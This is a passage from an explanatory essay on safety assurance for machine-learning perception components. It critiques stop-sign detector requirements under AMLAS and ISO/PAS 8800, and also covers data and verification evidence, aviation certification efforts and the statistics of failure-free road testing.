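Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of stop signs that a car could acceptably miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs it will meet in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The detector doesn't have to find a sign in every frame of the video, because the camera records many frames as the car approaches and a separate decision component combines the results. It does have to find the sign early enough for the car to stop comfortably, which depends on the car's top speed and its worst-case braking. From these considerations, and a similar analysis of false detections and misplaced signs, they arrive at three requirements:

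- The detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames where a sign exists within 80 metres.
- The probability of detecting a stop sign where there is none must be below 1 per cent in each frame.
- The detector must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

A sign's position matters because the sign may apply only to vehicles leaving a motorway. A car that wrongly locates such a sign on the main carriageway could stop abruptly in fast traffic.

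Paterson and colleagues list the factors behind the 95 per cent but not the arithmetic, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the car passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss at most one. Its camera records ten frames a second. At 30 mph the car takes about six seconds to cover the last 80 metres before a sign, so it gets about 60 frames of each one. If misses in different frames were independent, the chance of missing a given sign in ten particular frames would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. On that calculation, 95 per cent is far more than the car needs.

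However, misses on the same sign are correlated. A branch that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. If the 95 per cent is an average over all frames, the detector could pass even if it never detected 5 per cent of signs in any frame. The car would then drive through ten stop signs per 1,000 miles, ten times the limit.

If the 95 per cent applies to each sign separately, the detector may miss at most three of the 60 frames of any sign, so it can't miss a sign completely. The phrase "any stop sign" suggests this reading. Hawkins (2025) works through the same example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, under an international specification for AI in road vehicles, but writes "stop signs", which sounds more like a figure pooled across all signs. Under the stricter reading, a detector that misses the four most distant frames of every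 sign would fail, though the car would still have more than five seconds to react. And no one can show that a detector meets the requirement for every sign on every road. A better requirement would state what share of signs the detector may fail to find in time, which is the quantity the derivation started from.

The limit on false detections has a similar weakness. At ten frames a second, a 1 per cent limit allows one false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The decision component can ignore an isolated false detection, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may cause false detections in frame after frame until the car has passed it. Hawkins also words the limit ambiguously. Where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that it must report no sign in more than 99 per cent of such frames, but read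 literally, the requirement would allow a detector that reports a nonexistent sign in 98 per cent of them.

Eighty metres is only enough up to a certain speed. A car travelling at 40 mph can stop in that distance with a gentle deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. At 60 mph, even if the software reacts instantly, the car must decelerate at 4.5 metres per second squared, which few passengers would find comfortable.

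### Stage 2: requirements for the model

In stage 2, engineers turn the requirements allocated to the component into ML safety requirements, check that these are valid, and fill in a second argument pattern. The pattern's main claim is that the development of the model satisfies the allocated requirements. Two claims support it: the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated requirements, and the model satisfies the ML safety requirements. The second splits into claims about performance and claims about robustness.

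Test results can only support the claim that the model satisfies its requirements, not that the requirements are valid. If they aren't valid, even a high score doesn't show that the hazard is controlled. Engineers following the pattern therefore justify in writing how they translated real-world concepts into measurable ones, and why they left anything out. For instance, they can't test a response deadline on the model alone, because its speed depends on the hardware.

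For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues replace the three component requirements with a single performance requirement that its mean average precision in detecting a stop sign be at least 0.90. The robustness requirement is that the detector must keep this score in varied weather and light, and when signs are partly hidden or damaged.

### Intersection over union and mean average precision

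An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with a label and usually a confidence score. To decide whether a box is correct, developers compare it with the box that a person drew around the sign, using the **intersection over union** (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the boxes cover

If both boxes are 20 pixels square and one lies 5 pixels to the side of the other, they share 300 pixels and together cover 500, so the IoU is 0.6. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Developers choose a threshold, often 0.5, and count a box as correct only if its IoU reaches the threshold.

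They also have to choose how confident the detector must be before they count its box as a detection. A lower confidence setting raises recall but usually lowers **precision**, the share of reported signs that are real. For every possible setting, developers plot the precision *p* against the recall *r*. The **average precision** is the area under this curve:

AP = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*

**Mean average precision** (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all the classes the detector recognises, so it can hide poor performance on a single class. Hawkins's version of the example uses German images with 43 classes of traffic sign. A detector with an average precision of 0.92 on 42 classes and 0.06 on stop signs would have a mean of 0.90. The stop-sign requirement avoids this problem because it covers only one class. But it doesn't state an IoU threshold, and without one its figure of 0.90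 has no definite meaning.

### What a score of 0.90 guarantees

Detectors with the same mAP can behave differently. Suppose one detector finds 90 per cent of the signs with no false reports, but never finds the other 10 per cent. Its precision is 1 until recall reaches 0.9 and 0 after that, so its average precision is 0.90. Another detector finds every sign, but one in ten of its reports is false at every confidence setting. Its average precision is also 0.90.

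The first detector fails the 95 per cent requirement. Average precision cannot exceed a detector's highest recall, so a score of 0.90 guarantees only that the detector finds at least 90 per cent of the signs at its most permissive setting. A minimum score of 0.95 would guarantee 95 per cent at that setting, but not at the one confidence setting the car uses, because the score averages over all settings.

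The score doesn't determine the rate of false detections either, because precision compares false reports with correct ones, while the component requirement compares them with the number of frames. Imagine a drive with 100,000 frames, 1,000 of which show a stop sign. A detector that finds the sign in 950 of them and reports a false one in 1 per cent of the other frames makes 990 false reports. It is at the limit of both requirements, but its precision is only 49 per cent. On a test set with a sign in every picture, the same detector would have a much higher precision.

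The error in metres is the least certain of the three. Suppose a sign is 75 centimetres wide and the camera has a 45-degree view and takes pictures 1,920 pixels across. At 80 metres the sign is about 22 pixels wide. If the detector draws a box one pixel too large on every side, the IoU is still 0.84, well above the usual threshold. But software that estimated distance from the size of the box would put the sign at 73 metres, an error of nearly 7 metres when the limit is 1.2. A sideways error of 1.2 metres would move the box 35 pixels, entirely off the sign. IoU is therefore a good check on sideways errors but a poor one on errors along the road, unless a map or another sensor supplies the distance.

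To justify the threshold, Paterson et al. and Hawkins both propose calculating distances from the video images and showing that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. This would show that the test isn't too strict, but for safety, engineers need to show the converse, that any result that violates the 1.2-metre limit also fails the test.

Hawkins acknowledges that anyone who uses a composite metric must understand how its parts combine. Paterson and colleagues say that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance, and the AMLAS guidance warns that relying too much on one measure can produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. Their worked example is mainly meant to illustrate the process, but it doesn't follow this advice. The easiest remedy is to measure misses, false detections and position errors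 separately.

### Separate limits in a pedestrian-braking system

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a safety case with separate limits. SMIRK is a demonstration system, built for a simulator, that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Its developers published a complete AMLAS case for its learned component and adapted many of the requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020).

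| Failure | Stop-sign detector (component requirements) | SMIRK (model requirements) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Detection in 95% of frames within 80 m | At most 7% missed within 50 m; in 99% of five-frame sequences, no pedestrian within 80 m missed in more than one frame |
| False detection | Below 1% per frame | At most 0.1% per image within 80 m |
| Wrong position | Within 1.2 m | Within 50 cm |

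The five-frame limit addresses much of the correlation problem. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, every sequence containing that pedestrian fails the limit. If all pedestrians appear in about the same number of sequences, the detector can completely miss at most about 1 per cent of them. A pooled limit of 7 per cent on its own would allow it to completely miss 7 per cent.

The distances in SMIRK's requirements are also easier to trace to the hazard. The system looks for a pedestrian when the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds. At 70 km/h, the highest speed in its operating domain, a car covers 78 metres in that time, which is within the 80-metre limit.

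SMIRK's numerical requirements would not suit a driverless car, which has no driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian. SMIRK's developers judged that a driver could usually brake in that case, but could do nothing if the system braked suddenly for no reason. This may explain why the limit on false detections is so much stricter than the limit on misses.

SMIRK's requirement that the detector identify pedestrians with 93 per cent accuracy has a weaker basis, because it reuses a number that the AMLAS guidance gives as an example. The developers say they validated the number in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. That is some evidence that it works in their simulator, but they didn't derive it from an acceptable rate of collisions.

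### Rain, fog and damaged signs

The robustness requirement for the stop-sign detector covers six features:

- rain and fog, each at four levels from none to high;
- the angle of glare: none, 0, 30 or 60 degrees;
- ambient light: normal, bright or dark;
- obscuration of the sign: none, 10 per cent or 50 per cent;
- damage to the sign: none, minor or severe.

These values give 1,728 combinations. The requirement that mAP stay at 0.90 "over" these ranges could apply to each value, each combination, or all the images together. Under the last reading, good results on thousands of clear images could offset poor results on a few hundred foggy ones. Terms such as "medium" rain also need physical definitions so that two engineers don't classify the same image differently.

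The choice of features matters as much as their ranges. Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking for variation within the domain, variation from external causes such as weather, and the technology's known failure modes. The stop-sign list, which they call simplified, omits falling snow and dirty lenses. Paterson and colleagues say that a real safety case must justify the choice of features. Domain experts help set the ranges, so the argument depends on how well they know the roads where the car will drive.

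Some of these conditions may make the requirement impossible to meet. In fog so thick that nothing is visible beyond 50 metres, no camera can detect a sign 80 metres away. The car should slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see, or not drive at all. That decision has to be made at the level of the whole vehicle, and the engineers would have to return to stage 1 and change the requirement. Hawkins recommends that developers report such weaknesses to the engineers responsible for the whole system, who can then add other protection.

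SMIRK's developers took the opposite approach and kept the operating domain very small. The system works on simulated country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line. These limits allowed them to complete a safety case, but few real roads have such conditions for long.

### Expert review and simulation

The AMLAS guidance names two common ways to validate ML safety requirements. In a review, domain experts read the documents and judge whether a model that meets the requirements would make the system safe. In a simulation, engineers build an artificial system that meets the requirements and observe what happens in a set of scenarios.

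In a formal inspection, SMIRK's reviewers each studied the requirements alone from an assigned perspective, then met two weeks later to compare findings. The inspection produced two new robustness requirements. The detector must identify pedestrians regardless of their size, and it must do so regardless of their appearance. The developers also used capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals, to estimate how many problems remained undiscovered. For example, if one reviewer finds ten problems, another finds eight, and four are the same, the document probably contains about 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 problems. The reviewers have found 14 of them, so about six remain.

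This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and don't share blind spots. All of SMIRK's reviewers worked in automotive research and development at the organisations behind the paper, so they may well have overlooked the same things. Reviewers are good at noticing a missing requirement, but they can't tell by reading whether 0.90 is high enough.

Simulation is better suited to that question because it includes the decision component and the brakes. Engineers could lower the artificial detector's performance step by step until the simulated car begins to miss too many stops. The result depends on how they distribute the errors. The car will stop at practically every junction if the 5 per cent of missed frames are scattered at random, but it will drive straight through some if the same number of misses is concentrated on a few signs. Engineers therefore have to simulate the most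 dangerous pattern of errors that the requirement permits, and a vague requirement such as an mAP of 0.90 permits many. The simulated roads must also resemble real ones closely enough for the results to be meaningful.

### Other ways to derive the requirements

AMLAS describes what engineers must show in stage 2 but gives little help with how to do it. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) find that neither AMLAS nor SACE, York's companion method for whole autonomous systems, gives detailed guidance on how to write ML safety requirements or trace them back to the system. This is a notable admission, since Hawkins helped create both methods. Paterson and colleagues also list the definition of precise metrics among the open questions. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) meet a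 similar problem outside cars, in a driverless regional train that has to detect obstacles on the track.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins survey several alternatives. In one, Hu and colleagues use human perception as the standard, so if a driver can recognise an object in a distorted picture, the model should too. This replaces arbitrary levels of distortion with levels that engineers can measure by testing people. But a driver who can barely see a sign will probably slow down, and the car may not, so a car whose model only matches human eyesight may still be less safe than one driven by a person.

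Antonante and colleagues estimate the risk of a perception failure from its effect on the vehicle's navigation. Missing a stop sign at 80 metres, with many frames left in which to detect it, would then be much less serious than missing it at 30. Of the approaches in the survey, this one is most directly tied to the hazard. But the requirements depend on the software that plans the car's movements, so engineers may have to derive them again whenever that software changes.

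Salay and Czarnecki accept that nobody can fully specify a concept such as "pedestrian" and propose a partial specification. Engineers could describe a pedestrian as a jointed wireframe, for example, which reviewers could compare with the intent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider partial specification viable, though they expect monitoring during operation will have to cover what it leaves out.

Husen and colleagues work down from the system's goals using several kinds of model. One is STPA, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions such as failing to brake. They record the links between the models in a matrix but, as Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out, don't explain them. A link between "the car must stop at stop signs" and "mAP of at least 0.90" would look acceptable in such a matrix. Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest attaching a satisfaction argument to each link, which is a written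 explanation of why meeting the lower requirement satisfies the higher one. For the stop-sign detector, the argument would have to address clustered misses and the error in metres.

The metrics may also need to change. Si, Krini and colleagues argue that the usual quality criteria in computer vision don't account for safety, and construct reliability functions for pedestrian detection instead. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite Herd and Burton's proposal to adjust performance metrics for sample size, data set coverage and model calibration (how well the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). A recall of 95 per cent on 20 signs would then count for less than the same recall on 2,000.

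## What data, training and verification records can support

Once engineers have settled what a model must achieve, they collect data, train the model and verify it. These are stages 3 to 5 of AMLAS, and each produces records that go into the safety case. Test results and mathematical proofs are direct evidence about the model, while data audits and training logs are only backing evidence. For example, carefully chosen images make a good detector possible, but developers can still train a bad one on them.

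### Data

Paterson and colleagues support the claim that the data are sufficient with two narrower claims, that the data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible and that the collected images meet those requirements, which cover four properties of the data. A reviewer can check the second claim by counting and sampling the images. Showing that the requirements are good enough is much harder, and Paterson and colleagues list this among the open questions.

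**Relevance** is how well the data represent the system's surroundings and equipment. For the stop-sign detector, the images must be representative of those from the car's own camera and show only signs found on UK roads. In the worked example, the images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The developers argue that the two cameras perform comparably and have identical resolution, and they remove images of signs that don't apply in the UK.

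This satisfies the wording of the requirement, but the data set contains no British roads. German and British stop signs are almost identical red octagons, but the German ones normally stand on the right of the road instead of the left. A detector that relies partly on position may do worse in Britain. The developers can't fix this by mirroring the pictures, because the word STOP would be backwards. A few hundred photographs of British junctions, taken with the car's own camera, would test the relevance claim better than a comparison of camera specifications.

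**Accuracy** concerns errors that enter while people gather, process and label the data. The box around each stop sign must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. The developers cite the labelling staff's training and a random check of their boxes as evidence. But the requirement sets no maximum box size, so a box twice as wide and twice as high as the sign would pass, although its IoU with a tight box is only 0.25. Checking a sample of boxes also can't reveal signs that nobody labelled, so reviewers need to sample whole images. In the worked example, the staff learned to label partly obscured "vehicles", not signs. This is probably a slip, but reviewers should look for such mismatches between a claim and its evidence.

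**Balance** concerns the number of examples in each class. The worked example requires equal numbers for every sign in the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users. To get closer to this, the developers merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. Equal numbers are easy to check but have little to do with risk. Paterson and colleagues' general definition is better because it requires enough examples of each class to meet the safety requirements. German images also can't include British signs that Germany doesn't use. For instance, the British give-way sign has the words GIVE WAY on it, while the German one is a blank triangle.

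A data set can have enough examples of a class overall but too few of a group within it. Picardi and colleagues cite pedestrians pushing bicycles, whom earlier systems had failed to handle, and require the data to include enough of them. The woman who died in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, and a data set with thousands of ordinary pedestrians could have contained almost no one doing the same.

**Completeness** is how well the data cover the conditions in the robustness requirement. The detector needs samples of every viable combination of those conditions. With 43 classes of sign, the 1,728 possible combinations make 74,304 cases before the developers exclude any as unviable, and ten images of each would be about 743,000 images. The developers in the example record the conditions in each image and find too few with heavy rain. If they count only one condition at a time, they may find plenty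 of rainy images and plenty of dark ones without noticing that no image is both rainy and dark. They should also list the combinations they excluded, because otherwise they could excuse any gap by calling the missing combination unviable.

To make up for the shortage, the developers add synthetic rain to existing images. This supports the completeness claim only if synthetic rain affects the detector the same way real rain does. Software that draws streaks across a picture may leave out drops on the lens, spray from other vehicles and reflections from wet tarmac. If the same software produces the rainy verification images, a high score may show only that the detector can handle rain drawn by that software. The developers should therefore keep some photographs of real heavy rain for verification, even if they have too few for training.

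### Training

In stage 4, developers must show that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were appropriate for the safety requirements. The evidence is a development log. Developers often vary a model's structure and settings by hand until the results look good, and Picardi and colleagues proposed the log because they consider this unacceptable in safety-related work. A log entry might record that the model was memorising its training images, and that the developers responded with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The entry shows that the developers noticed a known problem and tried a recognised remedy, but only tests can show whether the remedy worked.

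For the stop-sign detector, the log records the choice of YOLO, an object detector that other developers have used in automated driving. Training starts from the parameters of a network built for an autonomous truck, on the grounds that trucks and cars encounter similar scenes. This is plausible, but a truck's camera may sit much higher than a car's, so the log should include references to test results that confirm the reasoning. Paterson and colleagues also expect developers who combine training techniques in a new way to show that the combination still works.

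The developers write the log themselves, so it is weak evidence if nobody else checks it. They may leave out failed experiments, or the log may describe a different version of the model from the one in the car. Version control would prevent mix-ups by linking each model to its data and training run, but Picardi and colleagues observed in 2020 that most machine-learning projects didn't use it.

Training involves chance, so repeated runs produce different models, and several may meet the requirements. Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting missed signs against false detections and choosing a Pareto-optimal model, one that no other candidate beats on one kind of error without being worse on the other. Suppose model A misses the sign in 3 per cent of frames and reports a false one in 0.8 per cent, while model B has rates of 4 and 0.3 per cent. Both are Pareto-optimal, because A misses fewer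 signs and B reports fewer false ones. A third model with rates of 4 and 0.9 per cent is not, because A is better on both. The choice between A and B depends on how the car reacts to each error, so the people who train the detector shouldn't make it alone.

Choosing the best candidate also inflates its score. Suppose fifty models would each find 95 per cent of signs in the long run, and the developers test them all on 1,000 signs. If the models' mistakes were independent, the best would score about 96.5 per cent by luck alone. The internal test results can therefore justify the choice of model but can't show how good the chosen model is.

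### Independent verification

In stage 5, a separate assurance team tests the finished model on the verification data. Picardi and colleagues would keep these images from the developers until the model is final. This prevents data leakage, in which information about the verification images influences training. Leakage can also happen by accident. A video contains dozens of nearly identical frames of each sign, and if some go into the training data and others into the verification data, the detector will be tested on signs it was trained on. Dividing the images by road or journey avoids this.

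For the verification data, the assurance team looks for difficult but realistic cases. Unlike the training data, these data don't have to be balanced or complete. For the stop-sign detector, the team adds images at the extremes of each range and images of combinations known to trouble human drivers or earlier automated vehicles, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. If no photographs of such a case exist, the team alters existing images.

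The resulting score is not an estimate of performance on the road. Suppose a detector finds 99 per cent of signs in easy conditions and 80 per cent in hard ones, and one sign in ten on the road appears in hard conditions. The detector would find about 97 per cent of signs on the road, but only 89.5 per cent in a verification set that is half hard images. Separate results for each condition are therefore more useful than a single score. A pass on the hard images is reassuring if the team has picked the right ones, but people cannot always predict which images a network will get wrong. The detector might miss a clean sign against a red-brick wall on a bright day, and nobody on the team would think to include that scene.

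Test results directly support the claim that the model met its requirement on the verification images. To extend this to the whole operating domain, the AMLAS pattern adds the claims that the images are sufficient to test the intent of the requirement, that verification was independent of development, and that the test platform is sufficiently like the operational one. If the developers repair the model using the images it failed on, those images become development data, and the team needs new ones to keep verification independent.

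### Proofs of robustness

Tests can cover only some of the possible inputs, whereas formal verification proves a property mathematically for every input in a defined set. The usual property for a neural network is **local robustness**, which means that small changes to a particular image don't change the output. For a model *h*, an image *x*₀ and a limit *ε*, the verifier tries to prove that

*h*(*x*) = *h*(*x*₀) for every image *x* in which no pixel value differs from *x*₀ by more than *ε*.

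One method is to treat each pixel as a range of values and calculate, layer by layer, the range that each number in the network can take. If the final score for "stop sign" must lie between 4.1 and 6.0, and the score for every other label must lie below 3.7, no permitted change can alter the label. If the ranges overlap, the method may have overestimated them, and the verifier needs a slower, more precise analysis. Paterson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such techniques didn't yet scale to the networks used in many industrial applications.

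A locally robust model can still be wrong, since a detector that misses a sign in the original image and in every slightly altered version meets the definition. The proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and small independent changes to pixels rarely resemble anything that happens on a road.

Paterson and colleagues therefore propose DeepCert, a tool that verifies a network against a model of a real condition such as fog. In a simple fog model, a single number *ε* sets how far each pixel moves towards the fog's colour *g*:

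*x*(*ε*) = (1 − *ε*)*x*₀ + *ε g*

At *ε* = 0 the image is clear, and at *ε* = 1 it is uniform fog. Tests at levels of 0.4 and 0.5 don't show what happens at 0.45, but a proof can cover every level up to the limit, though only for the images in the verification set. Proving that the label stays the same doesn't show that the box stays in the right place, so Paterson and colleagues would use another verification method for missed detections.

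In their illustrative plot, mAP falls as the fog thickens and drops below the required 0.90 when *ε* exceeds 0.5. They suggest that if 0.5 is more than the car will meet in normal operation, the developers may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement. But a perturbation level isn't a weather report. In real fog, less and less light from an object reaches the camera as the distance grows. By a common approximation, an object at distance *d* in fog with visibility *V* has

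*ε* = 1 − e^(−3*d*/*V*)

A sign 80 metres away reaches *ε* = 0.5 when visibility is about 350 metres, which is fairly thin fog. When visibility is 100 metres, the same sign is at 0.91, and it drops to 0.5 only when the car is about 23 metres away, the Highway Code's stopping distance for an alert driver at 30 mph. A limit that seems generous could therefore rule out driving at normal speeds in ordinary fog.

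The simple fog model also adds the same amount of grey to a nearby sign and to the trees far behind it, and it leaves out headlamp glare and moisture on the lens. The proof therefore needs a further claim, that the modelled images include those the camera would record in real fog up to a stated density. The AMLAS pattern allows for this claim by requiring developers to justify that the property they proved represents the intent of the requirement, and that the formal model represents both the network and its environment. Developers could test the claim by photographing the same signs in clear weather and in fog of measured density, then comparing the real foggy images with the modelled ones. If the two differ in ways that affect the detector, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it does not establish how the detector behaves in real fog.

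Paterson and colleagues also want the detector to be at least as good in fog as a highly competent human driver. The plot can't show whether it is until someone measures how well drivers recognise signs at the same fog levels.

### Explanations and calibrated confidence

Explanation methods try to show why a model produced an output. For images, they often produce a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the output. If the heatmaps for the stop-sign detector cover the sign and not the pole, this gives some support to the claim that the detector relies on the right features. Picardi and colleagues include interpretability among the properties a model needs, and they ask developers to argue that the interpretability requirements are right and that the model meets them.

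Some heatmaps are unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers. Several popular methods still produced almost the same heatmaps, so those heatmaps couldn't have depended much on what the network had learned. Other methods passed the check. Even a reliable heatmap explains only one image, and reviewers tend to read a sensible reason into it. A more direct test is to paint out the sign, leave the pole and see whether the detector still reports a stop sign.

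If the detector is well calibrated, nine in ten of the boxes it gives a confidence of 0.9 contain a stop sign. Evidence of calibration supports the claim that the decision component can use these scores to weigh the detector's reports. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that many networks were overconfident, and that a simple rescaling of their scores corrected most of the error on similar data.

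*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on increasingly distorted images. Calibration generally got worse as the distortion grew, and rescaling the confidence scores using clean images did not prevent this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks was the most robust to distortion. A detector that is well calibrated in clear weather may therefore be overconfident in fog, when a warning matters most. Calibration also has little bearing on missed signs, because they have no box and so no confidence score.

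A defeater is a reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case might be wrong. Each kind of evidence has typical defeaters.

| Evidence stream | Claim it can support | What must also be true | Typical defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data validation | The images meet the data requirements | Data of this kind are enough to develop a safe model | Every image comes from German roads |
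| Development log | The developers chose and trained the model by a sound process | The log is complete and describes the model in the car | The developers left out failed runs |
| Independent testing | The model meets its requirement on images kept out of development | The images represent the operating domain and its hard cases | Frames of the same sign are in the training data |
| Formal verification | The output stays correct for every modelled change to the verified images | The modelled changes match real ones | Real fog hides distant signs more than near ones |
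| Explanation methods | The model relies on the right features in the images examined | The explanation depends on what the model has learned | A network with random parameters gives the same heatmap |
| Calibration results | Reported confidence matches the rate of correct reports | Conditions resemble those of the calibration data | The detector is overconfident in fog |

### What road and aviation standards ask for

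ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI, manage data sets throughout their life cycle, verify and validate the result, and present an assurance argument. This process is close to AMLAS, and Paterson and colleagues list the specification among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported. As a publicly available specification, ISO/PAS 8800 has less standing than a full international standard.

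Aviation authorities ask for much the same evidence but are more cautious about where they will accept it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, compare the European and American approaches. They work for aerospace companies, which would have to certify products twice if the regulators disagreed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach **learning assurance**. It covers the planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements, generalises well and is robust.

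EASA expects documented data quality, tests on independent data and a record that connects each model to its data and training runs. Developers must also show that the model still behaves properly after they transfer it to the aircraft's hardware. EASA's guidance separates explanations for engineers and auditors from those for pilots and other users. It expects extra safety measures where nobody can fully understand the model's logic.

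EASA goes further than AMLAS by asking for quantifiable generalisation bounds. With such a bound, a developer might claim with 99 per cent confidence that the error rate on new inputs is no more than the measured rate plus a stated margin. For large networks, classical bounds based on the model's complexity are often too loose to guarantee anything useful. The usual bounds also assume that new inputs come from the same source as the sample, so a bound calculated from German images wouldn't necessarily hold in Britain. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on methods for approving machine learning, acknowledges that several areas need more research to find efficient and practicable ways to comply. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation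 into evidence about its AI component.

Aviation ranks components by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first reject learned components at levels A and B. A stop-sign detector with no backup would probably fall into one of those levels if aviation rules applied to cars.

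A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, is writing a standard called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Its first issue is similarly limited to supervised models that stop learning before deployment, at level C or below, according to the two bodies' August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The slides also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. That is too simple, because a detector can pass a threshold with all its misses concentrated on a few signs. However, the committee keeps the usual hazard assessment of the whole system.

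The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants requirements and supporting evidence for characteristics such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and its behaviour outside the operating domain. The objection is reasonable, because a well-documented process can still produce a poor model. But tests of the finished model are only as reliable as the test data, so a reviewer also needs records of how people collected and labelled those data.

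The FAA has already agreed on what evidence to accept in one low-risk case. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, who makes the decision. The function is at level D. The company described the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The network was only one part of a larger system, but the FAA did not relax its demands for that reason.

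Much of the aviation framework was still in draft in late 2026. The joint committee had planned to publish its standard in June 2026, after receiving about 1,800 comments in its first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents due in June 2027. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to answer comments on the proposal, and that a second proposal would apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released draft guidance in June 2026 on reinforcement learning and on advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present.

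In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the idea of proportionate evidence to the AI tools that organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output without such a check. By the same reasoning, a developer who uses one neural network to label the training images for another must either have every label checked or produce evidence that the labelling network is reliable.

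## How far test results reach when failures must be rare

Verification on a few thousand images can show that a detector usually finds stop signs. But the top claim of the safety case is about accidents, which are rare even for a fairly dangerous car. In principle, the developers could support that claim directly by driving the finished car until they have enough evidence, and a short calculation shows how far they would have to drive.

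### The failure-free testing rule

Suppose a car has *r* collisions per kilometre on average, and a collision is equally likely in every kilometre, whatever happened before. The chance that it drives *d* kilometres without a collision is then e^(−*rd*). The developers choose *d* so that this chance equals a small number *a*, which gives

*d* = −ln(*a*) ÷ *r*

If the car completes this distance without a collision, they can claim a rate below *r* with confidence 1 − *a*. For 95 per cent confidence, *a* is 0.05 and −ln(*a*) is 2.996, so the distance is about 3 ÷ *r*. The rule also works for separate trials, such as stop signs passed, if *r* is the chance of failure in each trial and is small.

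Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a car with a collision rate of *r* or worse would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the car is safe enough also depends on how likely that was before the test, so it may not be 95 per cent.

If the target is one collision per 3.85 million km, the car must drive about 11.5 million km without a collision to pass the test. A hundred test cars that each cover 100,000 km a year would take 14 months, which is expensive but possible. But a car that exactly meets the target has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. A car twice as safe has a 22 per cent chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance. The developers therefore need a car much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing.

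If they want to allow one collision, they have to add the chance of exactly one, and the condition becomes e^(−*rd*)(1 + *rd*) = *a*. The distance rises to 4.74 ÷ *r*, or 18.3 million km. They must also decide this before the test starts. If they plan for 11.5 million km and extend the test to 18.3 million only because the car has had a collision, a car right at the limit passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

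A software update is worse because, strictly, the new version is a different car and its distance count starts at zero. If the hundred cars get an update every month, they drive about 830,000 km on each version. Even if no version ever has a collision, that distance supports a claim no stronger than one collision per 278,000 km, which is fourteen times worse than the target.

### When the rule gives the wrong answer

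The calculation assumes that trials are independent, which is easy to overlook with a camera because its frames of the same sign are correlated. In the earlier example, the car was allowed to miss one stop sign in 200, so engineers need about 600 signs without a miss. An engineer who counted each of the 60 or so frames of a sign as a trial would reach 600 after only ten signs.

The test driving also has to resemble real use. Suppose nine-tenths of the 11.5 million km are on motorways. The other 1.15 million km, in towns, support only a weaker claim, of at most one collision per 380,000 km there. A customer who drives mostly in town would get little reassurance from the overall figure.

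Finally, reviewers have to recognise the failures, and if they notice only half of them, the required distance doubles. Collisions are hard to overlook, but subtler failures are harder to recognise. When a car brakes and no collision follows, the log doesn't show whether it needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that an assessor then has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, usually by simulation, and that the answer depends on the model used.

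### Conservative Bayesian inference

The failure-free rule uses only the car's test record. Bayesian inference can also use what else the developers know about the car. The assessor begins with a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But when the tests contain few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate.

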